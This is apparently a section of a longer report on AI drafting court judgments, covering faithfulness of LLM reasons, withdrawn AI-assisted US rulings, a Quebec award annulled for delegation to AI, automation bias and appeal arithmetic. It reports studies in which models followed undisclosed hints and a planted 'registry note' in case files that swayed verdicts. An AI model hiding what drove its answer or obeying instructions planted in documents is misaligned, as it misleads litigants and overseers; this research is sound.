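Reasons let a higher court check a decision. They also show the losing party that the judge understood their argument and had a ground for rejecting it. In writing out a decision, judges sometimes find that they can't justify the result they had in mind. Later parties can learn from the reasons how courts treat disputes like theirs, such as one over a six-year-old carpet.

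The procedural rules in England and Wales let a judge in a small claim keep the reasons as short and simple as the case allows. In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies* (1999), the Court of Appeal accepted that when a dispute depends on which witness is telling the truth, a judge who has summarised the evidence may need only to say whom he or she believes. A judge could therefore reject the tenant's story about the phone call in one sentence. Small claims judgments also do little to guide later cases, since they don't bind other courts and few are published. Longer written judgments can also be routine. Ferrari and colleagues quote a description of judges who "repeatedly write almost identical judgments".

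So it would be unfair to require a long explanation from an AI. An LLM could easily answer every point the tenant raised, and a sentence such as "she sent no message about the window" would give her something definite to challenge. A higher court could check that sentence against the case file. But the reasons would be a poor guide to later cases if updates to the model changed the results, as happened in the Kleros experiment.

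It is less clear that writing reasons disciplines an LLM's decisions. A designer can make the model analyse the evidence before it states a result. But if the result is in effect fixed before the model starts writing, the analysis will only justify it.

### Faults that a reader can find

An AI's citation to a law or case that doesn't exist is the easiest fault to catch, because anyone with a legal database can look it up. Karp and colleagues found one in an AI's answer to the Polish exam for procurement adjudicators, which cited a nonexistent Article 514(4) of the procurement law. A false quotation from a real case takes longer to find, because someone has to open the case and read it.

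Reasons can also cite real law and still fail to support the result. For example, a judgment might find that the stain is consistent with a leak and that the landlord never checked the window, but still make the tenant pay for the carpet. Claude's judgment in the Polish exam had a similar fault, because its reasons contradicted one another. Across the models, factual correctness averaged 72%, but the accuracy of the legal reasoning was below 40%.

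There is little good evidence that courts could use a second LLM to check whether reasons hold together. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human rights cases, LLM graders agreed with one another far more than with trained human annotators. They were also too generous about the hardest step, deciding whether a restriction on free expression was proportionate. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared LLM graders with a legal expert on 30 documents and found their agreement with the expert too uncertain to rely on.

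### Two rulings withdrawn on the same day

On 23 July 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings that staff had prepared with AI. Humans made both decisions, but the rulings show how errors in AI-written reasons are discovered.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion on 30 June in a securities case against CorMedix, a drug company. Grassley (2025), chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed errors in the opinion in a letter to Neals. The opinion attributed two quotations to the defendants that nobody alleged they had made, and it quoted words from earlier decisions that didn't contain them. It also misstated how some of those cases ended. The defendants' lawyers found the errors and wrote to the court three weeks after the ruling.

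In a letter to the federal courts' administrative office, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, without permission and against the judge's policy, and that the court had released an early draft through "human error", before the usual checks. Neals had given staff the policy only by word of mouth, but has since put it in writing. Grassley complained that the replacement opinion didn't mention the withdrawn one, but Neals pointed to a footnote that did.

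The Mississippi case was worse. Judge Henry Wingate had temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in schools and colleges. According to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026), his order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case, attributed four phrases to the law that weren't in it, and cited declarations from four people who appear nowhere in the record. The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order, kept the original off the public docket and wrote that "no further explanation is warranted", a phrase that Grassley's letter to Wingate (2025) criticises.

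Three months later, after Grassley's inquiry, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant", and blamed "a lapse in human oversight" because the draft had skipped the normal review. A second clerk now reviews every draft, and staff attach printouts of the cited cases.

Even the corrected order cited a 1974 appeal decision that Mississippi Today had questioned within days. In October 2026 the federal appeals court found that no such decision existed. The court overturned Wingate's later injunction in the same case and ordered the case moved to another judge. It called the original order a "botch job", according to ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026), but imposed no sanction.

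In both cases, lawyers found the errors quickly. A tenant without a lawyer would notice if a judgment named the wrong landlord, but might never discover an invented quotation or even know to look for one. The federal courts' interim guidance, issued eight days after the withdrawals, suggests only that users consider whether to disclose AI use, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

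Wingate defended the Mississippi order by calling its errors "clerical". The ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations* reports that he compared changing the order to making corrections that leave the substance of a ruling alone. If he was right, the invented declarations and quotations contributed nothing to the result, although the order presented them as support for it. Otherwise, he needed to reconsider the result as well as the text.

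### Did the reasons produce the result?

Researchers test whether an LLM's reasons are faithful by changing something and checking whether the answer changes with it. In one kind of test, they add a hint to the question that points to a particular answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), summarising this work, reports that models often relied on the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning, and that newer reasoning models also seldom disclosed hints that had clearly influenced them. In a court case, the hint might be a remark in the claim form that another court has already accepted the claimant's story.

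Sadhu, Arora and Seth applied a related test to law in *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026). They kept the facts of a case the same but changed the legal authority. For example, a model might first decide whether prison staff violated a detainee's right to private life by reading the detainee's medical letters, and then whether the same conduct violated the ban on torture and inhuman treatment. They tested seven open-weight models, usually on 30 cases for each comparison.

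| Cases | What changed | Share of answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| US decisions citing a precedent | Name of the precedent, replaced by "Doe v. Roe" | 0–22% |
| European human rights and US Supreme Court cases | Treaty article or area of law in question | 30–77% |
| Confidentiality agreements | Contractual obligation in question | 43–50% |
| Confidentiality agreements where the two correct answers differ | Contractual obligation in question | 50–67% |

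The models named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of their answers. Two things made this easier: the instructions told them to name the authority they relied on, and the question often contained the correct one.

An unchanged answer isn't always a fault either. The detainee might have a weak case under both articles, so a model could correctly answer no twice. Replacing a precedent's name may also make no difference if the surrounding text still explains the rule. The last row avoids these problems because every answer in it should have changed, but it covers only 12 cases per model.

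Ordinary mistakes could explain most of the shortfall in that row. The models answered 58% to 77% of the contract questions correctly. If a model were right 70% of the time and its mistakes on the two questions were independent, it would get both right in 49% of cases and both wrong in 9%. Its answer would therefore change in 58% of cases, even if it always tried to apply the clause it named. The models may therefore have tried to apply the law they cited, but the experiment still shows that a correct citation is weak evidence that the result depended on that law.

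Sadhu and colleagues also added a fake "registry note" to human rights cases, instructing the model to find a violation. Five models gave that answer in 73% to 96% of cases, though only about half the cases were real violations. Their answers differed from the ones they gave without the note in 19% to 41% of cases. This was only 3 to 7 percentage points more than when the researchers reworded the question for three models, but 14 and 28 points more for the two Qwen models. A party who hid such a note in an exhibit could sometimes change the result, and the judgment might still discuss the right article at length.

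Other researchers look inside the model for the answer it is leaning towards. Sadhu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Li and colleagues that did this for nine models. The internal answer matched the one in the written reasoning at only 61.9% of steps. The study didn't use legal cases, and a mismatch halfway through doesn't necessarily make the reasoning dishonest, since a judge may also lean towards one side while writing out the other side's argument. But the result is a reason not to read an LLM's analysis as a record of how it decided.

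With some commercial models, nobody outside the company can read the whole analysis. The human rights study used a closed model that did substantial hidden reasoning, which the researchers paid for but never received. The model also tended to choose the most common outcome in such cases. If it did that in the deposit dispute, the tenant might read a careful discussion of her photographs when the result was really based on whether tenants usually win.

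A court could test whether the stated reason decided the case without access to the LLM's hidden reasoning. Suppose the LLM rejects the tenant's account because she never mentioned the leaking window in her messages. The court could add such a message to a copy of the file and run the case again several times, because some answers change by chance. If she lost just as often, the missing message probably didn't decide the case, unless the judgment gave another ground that was enough by itself.

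### Judges have unstated reasons too

Human judges might do badly in the same test. Posner and Saran argue that a model trained on published opinions would be unlikely to learn the sympathy that apparently influenced judges in the war crimes experiment, because judges leave it out of what they write. Legal realists have argued since the early twentieth century that such unstated influences are common.

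Courts rarely investigate how a decision-maker actually reached a decision. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court held that a party shouldn't have been allowed to question a government official about how he had reached a decision, and compared him to a judge, who can't be questioned that way either. An appeal court likewise reviews the reasons a judge gave and doesn't ask what else influenced the judge. It would be inconsistent to reject an AI merely because its reasons are an incomplete account of how it decided.

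The comparison is less reassuring when one model decides many cases, because the same unstated preference could affect all of them while each judgment contained only respectable legal grounds.

### A true account or a public justification

If the duty to give reasons requires a true account of the decider's thinking, courts can't yet rely on an LLM to fulfil it. They would at least need to test which grounds affected the result, and models with hidden reasoning would be hard to accept. Many human judgments would also fail this standard. A true account might not even help the losing party. Rationale extraction, for instance, picks out the passages that most influenced a model's prediction, but a tenant can't do much with the information that the word "carpet" strongly influenced the result. Legal experts have also disagreed with the passages it selects.

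The duty might instead require a public justification, meaning grounds that other people can test, regardless of how the decider arrived at them. An LLM could meet this standard where the law leaves little room for choice, as with the landlord's late list or the carpet's remaining value, because anyone can check the dates and repeat the calculation. The Polish judgments would still fail, but for faults that a better model could correct.

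Public justification offers much less protection in a close case. Suttle and Lillis had LLMs argue both sides of every appeal in their trials, and an LLM could just as easily write a plausible judgment for either the landlord or the tenant. A court could decide the case by tossing a coin and have the LLM justify the result. The reasons might pass every check even though nobody had weighed the evidence about the window. Public justification also protects people only if somebody tests the reasons, and in a small claim the losing party may be the only person who reads them.

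The law doesn't fully adopt either view. Judges don't have to report everything that influenced them, but a judgment wouldn't stand if the judge had admitted ruling against a tenant because of her race, even if the written reasons were good. A similar standard for an AI would require grounds that hold up when others check them, and tests showing that those grounds affect the result while irrelevant details don't. In the deposit dispute, one inexpensive test would be to add the message about the leak and see whether the result changes.

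Sometimes an LLM would reach different results when run twice on the same file. Its written reasons couldn't explain why the tenant lost, since the same evidence had also produced a judgment in her favour. A court could send such a case to a human judge, who might give a single sentence of reasons saying which party they believed. That sentence might be no more faithful than the LLM's reasons, but the judge could at least have asked the tenant when her call took place.

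## Is a judge who approves an AI draft still deciding the case?

Most plans for AI in the courts keep a human judge who signs the result. The signature makes the judge formally responsible, but it doesn't show whether the judge weighed the case or just found nothing obviously wrong with the draft. Briggs doubts that a litigant really has a human judge if that judge only approves a draft, and also asks how judges would develop, or even keep, their skills if they spent their careers reviewing decisions instead of making them.

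A judge who accepts every word of an AI draft has still decided the case if the judge knew the file well enough to disagree and would have changed the draft after reaching a different view. In April 2026, a Quebec court had to judge an arbitrator by a similar standard.

### An award based on cases that don't exist

Centre de Santé Osman provides care for adults in Montreal under contracts with a public health authority, which is now part of Santé Québec. It claimed about C$1.2 million for a period when it had beds ready but received no payment. The authority refused in August 2021 and confirmed its refusal that November. The contracts allowed 90 days for a formal notice of disagreement, but ARIHQ, the association that represents such providers, did not send one until August 2024.

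Michel Jeanniot, an arbitrator from an agreed list of ten, heard both sides for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because the notice was late. His reasoning relied on an article, three court decisions and an arbitration award. According to the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), nobody could find the article, and the decisions and the award did not exist. The reference numbers of the three decisions led to unrelated cases.

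ARIHQ and Osman first argued that a contract can't shorten the three years the law allows for such claims. Judge Martin Sheehan rejected this argument. A Quebec court can't annul an award just because the arbitrator misread the law, and the province's Court of Appeal had already accepted contractual notice periods of this kind. So the arbitrator's result may well have been right, but Sheehan still annulled the award and told the parties to choose a new arbitrator. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes this as apparently the first time a state court has set aside an AI-drafted award.

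Santé Québec had objected that the use of AI is not a legal ground for annulment. Sheehan agreed, but he found a serious breach of the arbitration procedure, which is a ground. People who choose an arbitrator are entitled to a decision from that person. Sheehan quoted the maxim "he who decides must hear", which means that a party has had a real hearing only if the person who listened also decides. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, so that the award reflects their own opinion. Finally, he repeated the Court of Appeal's observation that people often discover a first impression was wrong only when they try to write reasons for it, and an arbitrator who approves finished reasons has not tried to write them.

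The rule still lets arbitrators use researchers, clerks and translators, and consult colleagues, as long as they remain responsible for the writing. Sheehan added that an award might survive if the AI's role was minimal or concerned a minor point. In this case, the arbitrator's own reasoning rested only on false authorities. Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role of checking the result.

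### If the citations had been real

As the law firm Gowling WLG points out, the court inferred that the arbitrator had delegated the decision because every authority in his analysis was invented or irrelevant. This is good evidence that nobody checked the citations, but weaker evidence that an AI made the decision. The arbitrator might have concluded after the hearing that the notice was years late, then asked an AI to write that up. In that case, he would have been careless about the law but still made the decision himself.

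Delegation is harder to detect when every citation is real. An arbitrator could give the whole file to a better model and sign its draft unread, and the award would look normal. Legal databases and better models should also make false citations rarer, so courts will lose this clue even if delegation becomes more common.

An American case shows how little the other clues prove. John LaPaglia lost an arbitration against Valve, which runs the video game shop Steam, and in April 2025 he asked a federal court in California to annul the award. Law360's *Consumer Wants Steam Award Axed, Says Arbitrator Used AI* (2025) reports his allegation that the arbitrator had mentioned using AI to write articles and wanted to finish quickly because of a trip to the Galápagos Islands. The award came 15 days after the final written arguments, according to *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, an article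 from SVAMC, a Silicon Valley arbitration centre.

In his petition, LaPaglia also complained that the award contained claims nobody had put in evidence, such as a remark about horror elements on the gaming platform Roblox. His lawyer's law clerk had asked ChatGPT about the paragraph containing that remark, and ChatGPT answered that its awkward, repetitive style suggested AI had written it. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) quotes the petition and Valve's reply, in which Valve called the ChatGPT answer LaPaglia's only evidence.

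An arbitrator can write an award of fewer than 30 pages in fifteen days, and many people write awkwardly without AI. The facts from outside the record are a more serious complaint, because the parties couldn't respond to them, but a human arbitrator could have added them from memory. The court dismissed the petition in December 2025 without considering these complaints, because the dispute didn't involve more than $75,000, as jurisdiction required. The law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that he doubts a hallucinated citation alone would be enough to overturn an American award, so the Quebec arbitrator's award might have survived in the United States.

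### A judge who disclosed his use of AI

A British tax judge avoided such guesswork by explaining what he had used AI for. In *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), Judge Christopher McNall of the First-tier Tribunal (Tax Chamber) had to decide which documents the tax authority, HMRC, should hand over in eleven appeals worth about £15 million. He worked from written submissions, with no hearing and no witnesses whose honesty he had to assess. He used AI mainly to summarise the documents, checked the summaries himself and did his legal research without it. He described the judgment he applied, including how he weighed the arguments and set the terms of the order, as "entirely mine".

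McNall relied on an earlier tax ruling, *Medpro*, under which a fair reading of the decision must make clear that the judge exercised independent judgment. His own decision does this well. He thought both sides' positions were too rigid and wrote a compromise. He also departed from the tribunal's usual rule by ordering HMRC to hand over documents that hurt its case. But an LLM could write a sensible compromise too, so the *Medpro* test has much the same weakness as looking for false citations. McNall's account of how he worked is better evidence than the style of his decision, because a judge who had signed an unread draft would have to lie to give a similar account.

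### Do people follow the machine?

The usual worry about sign-off is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Much of the research on courts concerns risk scores, which estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to return to court. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, reports that people follow these scores less than one might expect. In one laboratory experiment, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, advice made participants more accurate, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm alone.

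Evidence from real courts is less clear. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with risk assessments, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In the first randomised field trial to give judges such scores, the tool's bail recommendations were wrong more often than the decisions of judges who hadn't seen them, and were unnecessarily harsh. Judges who followed the recommendations automatically would have made worse decisions.

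A risk score leaves the judge to work out the result and the reasons, but a draft judgment supplies both, which could make it harder to resist. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Explanations that helped people check the evidence could reduce the problem. A fluent draft judgment is closer to a free-form explanation, unless it links each finding to the documents.

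They built an assistant on the second principle for the Los Angeles County Superior Court, which is also piloting Learned Hand's drafting software. The assistant checks requests for default judgment in debt cases against seven requirements, such as whether the debt is too old to sue for. For each one, it recommends an answer and highlights the relevant passage in the filing. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those using the assistant were 6% more accurate and 26% faster. On requirements that took a lot of searching, it cut errors by up to 62%.

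This is encouraging evidence that people can check documents better with AI, although the students had more time than court staff and may have checked more carefully. It is weaker evidence about contested cases, because the students had to find a date or a signature in the file. The judge in the deposit dispute has to decide whether the tenant really phoned about the leak, which a highlighted passage can't settle.

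The largest trial with real judges took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. Of these judges, 1,197 received an AI assistant and training in how to use it, 180 received the assistant and a general course on law and technology, and 182 took only the general course. The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4 models and a database of Pakistani law. In a district where about a fifth of the judges had received the assistant and the training in how to use it, the estimates imply that the courts resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. The rate of appeals didn't rise.

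The researchers could also read the judges' prompts. Nearly 60% asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently settled the substance and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge asked the AI to assess the right decision, produce the reasoning or write an order without much guidance. Mehmood and colleagues call this last kind of request "substantive AI delegation".

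The one-fifth figure is a share of prompts, not cases, and a judge who asks for an AI's opinion may still reject it. But judges asked for these opinions in a project that stressed checking the output and left every decision to them. The appeal rate offers only limited reassurance, because it covers less than a year after the first judges' training and people can appeal only against mistakes they notice.

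### How many minutes a case gets

Whether a judge can properly review a draft depends largely on how much time the judge has. The Pakistani judges decided an average of 115 cases a month and spent 16.2 hours a week on legal research and writing judgments. That is about 70 hours a month (16.2 × 52 ÷ 12), or about 37 minutes per case. If AI drafts allowed them to decide twice as many cases in the same hours, they would have about 18 minutes for each.

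| Workload | Time per case |
|---|---|
| Pakistani trial judge, research and writing | 37 minutes |
| The same judge with twice as many cases | 18 minutes |
| Forty drafts in a three-hour morning | 4.5 minutes |
| Los Angeles staff checking a default judgment request | 4 minutes |

The last row describes what happens now, without the assistant. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court's lawyers spend four minutes on each request, and the average file has about 55 pages, which leaves just over four seconds a page. The researchers audited 188 cases where the court had granted default judgment and found that 4% should have failed entirely and 10% should have led to a smaller sum. In another 32%, the creditor should have had to correct the papers first. A judge's approval after such a short check does little to guarantee a correct decision, whether a person or a machine prepared the file.

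The court might be able to afford to check these cases more carefully. The research assistants who audited them took 14.1 minutes per case, about ten minutes longer than the court's staff. Spending that extra time on 30,000 requests a year, the court's upper figure, would add about 5,000 hours of work, enough for roughly three full-time lawyers.

Contested cases are harder because the judge has to read and compare two accounts. In the deposit dispute, a judge who reads the lease, looks at the photographs and considers what both people say about the window has already done most of the work of deciding. The AI then saves only the time it takes to write the judgment. It can save much more if the judge reads only the draft, but then the judge can't tell whether the draft has left out an important photograph. Even the specialist examiners of the Polish procurement exam missed the flaws at first.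 A court that expects very large savings from AI drafts is therefore probably relying on judges not to read the files.

### Making the review real

One remedy is to have judges record their own view before they see the draft. This should reduce anchoring, the pull of a figure or opinion that a person sees first. Thomson Reuters describes a study of 167 American federal magistrate judges in which anchoring and similar biases influenced decisions. A judge who first reads that the tenant should get £623.67 may find it hard to reach an independent figure. In the deposit dispute, the record could be as short as one sentence on who caused the stain and another on whether the walls show ordinary wear. In the AAA's system, by contrast, the AI's analysis comes before the human's.

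The record would also help reveal whether a judge is delegating decisions to the AI. If a judge's first view often differed from the draft but the final judgment almost always followed the draft, the court would have a reason to ask why. But a judge could defeat the system by recording a vague first view, and an honest record requires reading the file first, which uses up much of the time AI was supposed to save. The method therefore makes most sense for the few questions in a case that depend on evaluating evidence, and judges could leave dates and interest to the software.

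Spot checks would take less time. A second judge could decide a random sample of cases from the files alone, without seeing the draft or the result. For a judge with 2,000 cases a year, roughly the load in Brazil, checking one in 50 would mean 40 cases. At 37 minutes each, that is about 25 hours of a colleague's time, plus any hearings. Two judges will sometimes disagree even without AI, so the court would need to know how often that happens before attributing disagreements to the drafts. Spot checks also wouldn't catch a judge who signs good drafts without reading them, because they measure only whether the results are sound.

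The court could catch that judge by occasionally inserting a draft with a deliberate mistake, such as a judgment that ignores the photograph of the window, and checking whether the judge noticed. It would have to stop these drafts before they reached the parties. If a judge caught 30 of 40 planted errors in a year, their true detection rate would be between about 60% and 86%. That range is narrow enough to identify someone who signs everything, but not to rank careful judges. Judges might also learn to look for the kinds of mistakes the court usually plants and overlook others.

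Courts could also keep logs of how judges use AI. Briggs notes that Brazilian judges may choose whether to mention AI in a decision, but the court's system must record its use automatically. A detailed log could settle the question that Sheehan had to answer by inference, because it would show what the judge asked the AI to do and whether the judge opened the evidence before signing. But such a log would expose the judge's deliberations, which the Quebec Superior Court treats as secret in arbitration. It could also be used to control judges, much like the FaXin alerts to supervisors in China. An independent inspector could check the logs for drafts that judges approved without reading, and not tell court managers how often each judge disagreed with the AI.

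Disclosure to the parties is easier, but they don't learn much if they are told only that the judge used AI. A list of the tasks the AI did, like McNall's, is more useful. If the tenant knows that an AI summarised her messages, she can check whether the judgment overlooks one about the window. She still can't tell how carefully the judge checked the summary, so disclosure works best alongside logs or planted errors.

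None of these measures fully addresses the worry that judges will lose their skills. Judges could protect those skills by deciding some cases without an AI draft, and the court could use those cases as a comparison for its spot checks. The Pakistani trial doesn't show whether that would be enough. The quality of the judges' written opinions didn't measurably fall, but the trial didn't test how well they worked after losing access to the assistant. The judges also averaged 11.5 years of judicial experience, most of it from before such tools existed. A new judge who started out by approving drafts would have had much less practice at realizing, halfway through writing a judgment, that the other side should win.

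## Who answers for a wrong decision, and do appeals correct it?

A judge who signs an AI draft takes responsibility for it, and Brazil's rules make this explicit for judges who use private AI tools. No judge signs an autonomous decision, and who answers for it depends on whether the issue is correcting the case, disciplining or removing the decider, compensating the victim, or answering to the public.

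### Four parts of accountability

| Part | When a judge decides | When software decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the case | A higher court, sometimes the same judge | A higher court, or the court that runs the system |
| Discipline or removal | A judicial conduct body | Nobody for a single mistake, though the court or ministry can withdraw the system |
| Compensation | Rarely anyone | The ministry if a law says so, perhaps the vendor, otherwise nobody |
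| Answering to the public | A named judge | The minister or senior judge who chose the system |

The last column is partly a forecast, because courts have rarely faced these questions. Correction should change least, since an appeal challenges the decision, whoever made it. Victims of wrong decisions would also lose little compensation, because they seldom get any now. The D.C. Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court in Washington, held that immunity barred a claim for damages over a judge's sentencing rulings. English law allows damages for a judge's honest mistake only in narrow cases, such as unlawful detention.

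Discipline is harder to apply to software. A court can withdraw a model, much as it might remove a judge, but it is unlikely to do so over one bad judgment when the model decides thousands of cases.

Even for human judges, discipline over AI use is new and uneven. According to The Portugal Post's *European Courts Draw Hard Line* (2026), Spain's judicial council fined a judge €1,000 after the judge used ChatGPT to draft a ruling and forgot to delete the prompts and replies from the text. The disciplinary prosecutor wanted a suspension for "unacceptable ignorance", but the panel punished only the disclosure of case information to an outside service. A judge who used a court's own secure system to write the same draft would not have committed that offence.

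A New York bill would go further by making it misconduct for a judge to issue an order containing invented legal authority, according to the Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026). A state commission would consider how culpable the judge was, whether the invented authority affected the outcome and whether to impose a sanction. But if an AI issued the order alone, the commission would have no judge to investigate, so the law would have to name someone else, such as the official who approved the system.

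Lawyers are sometimes to blame for errors in court decisions. In Georgia, a court order denying a murder defendant a new trial repeated fictitious citations that a prosecutor had produced with AI, and the prosecutor was reprimanded, according to Dawn's *Prosecutor reprimanded after AI errors in murder case* (2026). If the court's own model generates a fictitious case, there is no lawyer to blame for supplying it.

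The remaining party that might answer for a wrong decision is the vendor. A court's contract could make the vendor repair faults or pay for them, but the losing party normally could not enforce it. Product liability law might give that party a claim, though the law is unsettled. *OpenAI, Court Officials Escape Claims Over Attorney’s AI-Disciplinary Referral* (Mealey's, 2026) describes a suit by a lawyer who had filed a brief with AI-generated errors. The judge dismissed the suit in July and declined to decide the product liability claims against OpenAI. Even a ruling on those claims would have concerned a tool that a lawyer chose to use, not one that a court imposed on both parties.

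### The judge who allegedly left a ruling to AI

In August 2026 a US federal court had to consider whether immunity protects a judge who lets AI make the whole decision. The case, *Phillips v. Parlade*, arose from a Nevada divorce. Yona's *No Can Sue* reports that the state judge, Mari Parlade, denied five of T. Matthew Phillips's motions as frivolous on the ground that they lacked a heading required by the local rules. Phillips, a lawyer representing himself, said the heading was there but not in capital letters. He concluded that an AI had missed it and that Parlade had not checked.

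The overlooked heading is weak evidence that Parlade used AI, because an LLM would be unlikely to miss a heading just because it was in capitals, whereas a simple text search or a tired clerk might. The court never decided whether Parlade had used AI, and *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI* (Berman, 2026) points out that no fact in the ruling supports the allegation.

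Phillips argued that a judge who delegates everything to a machine has not performed a judicial act and has acted without jurisdiction. Either would have removed the immunity of the judge he was suing. Judge Gloria Navarro of the District of Nevada rejected both arguments on 12 August. To decide whether the act was judicial, she considered whether it was a normal judicial function, whether the events took place in the judge's chambers, whether the dispute concerned a case before the judge, and whether it arose from dealings with the judge in an official capacity. Issuing a ruling in a pending case is clearly a normal judicial function, and nothing suggested that the events happened outside chambers. Phillips also cited no authority for a clear absence of jurisdiction. Navarro dismissed the case with prejudice, so Phillips can't file the same claim again.

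The alleged use of AI made no difference because the test concerns the kind of act, not the thinking behind it. But the ruling doesn't permit judges to delegate their decisions. Phillips could still have sought an appeal or a writ, an order from a higher court to a lower one. A litigant can also complain to a judicial conduct body, because immunity from damages does not prevent discipline. A higher court could also overturn a ruling because the judge had not really made it, much as the Quebec court annulled the arbitrator's award.

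A vendor might try to claim the same immunity. In *Antoine v. Byers & Anderson* (1993), the US Supreme Court refused absolute immunity to a court reporter who had failed to produce a transcript, partly because reporters do not exercise the kind of judgment that immunity protects. A vendor might therefore have to argue that its software does exercise such judgment. Few companies would want to argue this while also promising that a human remains in charge.

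Judges have immunity mainly so that they can decide without fear of being sued. That reason doesn't apply to software, so a legislature could make the state pay for an AI's mistakes without making its decisions more cautious. If 3% of decisions were wrong and each cost someone £900, full compensation would average £27 per case. The state might be able to afford that, but it could compensate people only if it knew their cases had been decided wrongly.

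### How many mistakes an appeal would catch

Many people would say that software can decide cases as long as the loser can appeal to a human. The European Commission's report *on the application of Regulation (EC) 1896/2006* (2015) similarly concludes that the automated payment order procedure for cross-border debts protects debtors' rights because they can easily object and the rules ensure that the papers reach them.

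Appeals leave most wrong decisions uncorrected if few of the wronged parties appeal. Suppose, for illustration, that a system decides 100,000 claims and gets 3% of them, or 3,000, wrong. If 5% of the wronged parties appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, the appeals correct 120 decisions and leave 2,880 uncorrected.

| Wronged parties who appeal | Appeals | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes that stand |
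|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150 | 120 | 2,880 |
| 20% | 600 | 480 | 2,520 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| 100% | 3,000 | 2,400 | 600 |

These percentages are assumptions, but a 3% error rate is plausible. In the Los Angeles audit, 4% of the default judgments the court granted should have been denied entirely.

The same arithmetic applies to human judges, so it is not by itself a reason to prefer them. But it shows that accuracy in the first decision matters more than many defenders of appeals assume. If the error rate were halved to 1.5%, 1,440 mistakes would stand even if only 5% of wronged parties appealed. That is fewer than would stand at the original error rate if half of them appealed. An AI that made clearly fewer mistakes than judges could therefore leave fewer people with a wrong result, even with a weak right of appeal.

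### Who objects, and who doesn't

Real appeal rates cover all decisions, right and wrong, so they are hard to compare with this calculation. In Beijing's internet court, parties appealed about 2% of rulings. If 3% of the rulings were wrong, the appeals could have reached at most two thirds of the mistakes, and only if nobody appealed a correct ruling. The true share was probably much lower.

Objection rates for payment orders are also hard to interpret, because a defendant who doesn't object may owe the money or may not have read the letter. Objecting to the European cross-border orders was easy, since defendants had 30 days and needed neither a lawyer nor a reason. The European Commission found that defendants opposed about 4% of these orders in Austria, 16% in Germany and over 50% in Greece. Austria and Germany both processed the applications automatically, so automation alone can't explain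 the difference between them. These figures are more than ten years old, and the procedure dealt with only 12,000 to 13,000 applications a year.

Domestic payment orders are far more common. *Geschäftsentwicklung der Mahnsachen vor den Amtsgerichten* (JM NRW, 2026), a table from the justice ministry of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, lists 1,802,138 cases there in 2025. The court issues the first order without checking whether the debtor owes the money, according to the European e-Justice Portal, and the debtor has two weeks to object. If 1% of those claims were unfounded, about 18,000 debtors a year would have to object to avoid an order for money they didn't owe.

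Stuttgart's court has automated payment orders since 1982. Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg's *Modernisierung Online-Mahnverfahren* (2024) reports about 30 million cases, which led to more than 20 million enforcement orders. A creditor can get an enforcement order if the debtor doesn't object to the payment order, so debtors didn't object at that stage in roughly two thirds of cases. They objected in less than a third, because the remaining cases also include claims that debtors paid or creditors dropped.

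An appeal against a small claims judgment takes more effort. In England, the losing party usually has 21 days to appeal, needs permission, and must show that the decision was wrong or that a serious procedural fault made it unjust. The tenant in the deposit dispute would be appealing over £249.47, the difference between the two possible awards, so she might reasonably give up even if she was right about the window. An appeal court would also be reluctant to disturb a finding about the phone call, because the first judge had heard both witnesses. If an AI had only read the file, the court would not have that reason to defer, and a human could decide the question afresh. This would make the appeal more useful to her, but it would also require the hearing that automation was supposed to avoid.

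A company with many claims has more reason to appeal than a tenant or borrower, because it can spread the cost across its future cases. It is also more likely to have a lawyer who notices a mistake. If the court adjusted its AI in response to successful appeals, it would mostly fix mistakes that had hurt these companies, and tenants and borrowers would go on losing because of mistakes that nobody had reported.

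In Estonia, the right to object to a payment order did not protect payday loan borrowers well enough. "We're just creating more debtors," the judge Kai Härmand told ERR News, which put the number of consumer credit debtors in Estonia at more than 80,000. The courts stopped using payment orders for these loans rather than wait for each borrower to object.

### One mistake in thousands of cases

Mistakes by one system also tend to occur together. Suppose 3,000 of the 100,000 claims depend on the same rule, such as whether a landlord who sends his list late loses his deductions. If many judges decide these cases independently and each has a 3% chance of getting the rule wrong, about 90 cases will go wrong, and the number will nearly always be between 70 and 110. If one model applies the same reading to every case and has a 3% chance of misreading the rule, the average is still 90 wrong decisions,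 but there is a 97% chance that it gets none of the cases wrong and a 3% chance that it gets all 3,000 wrong.

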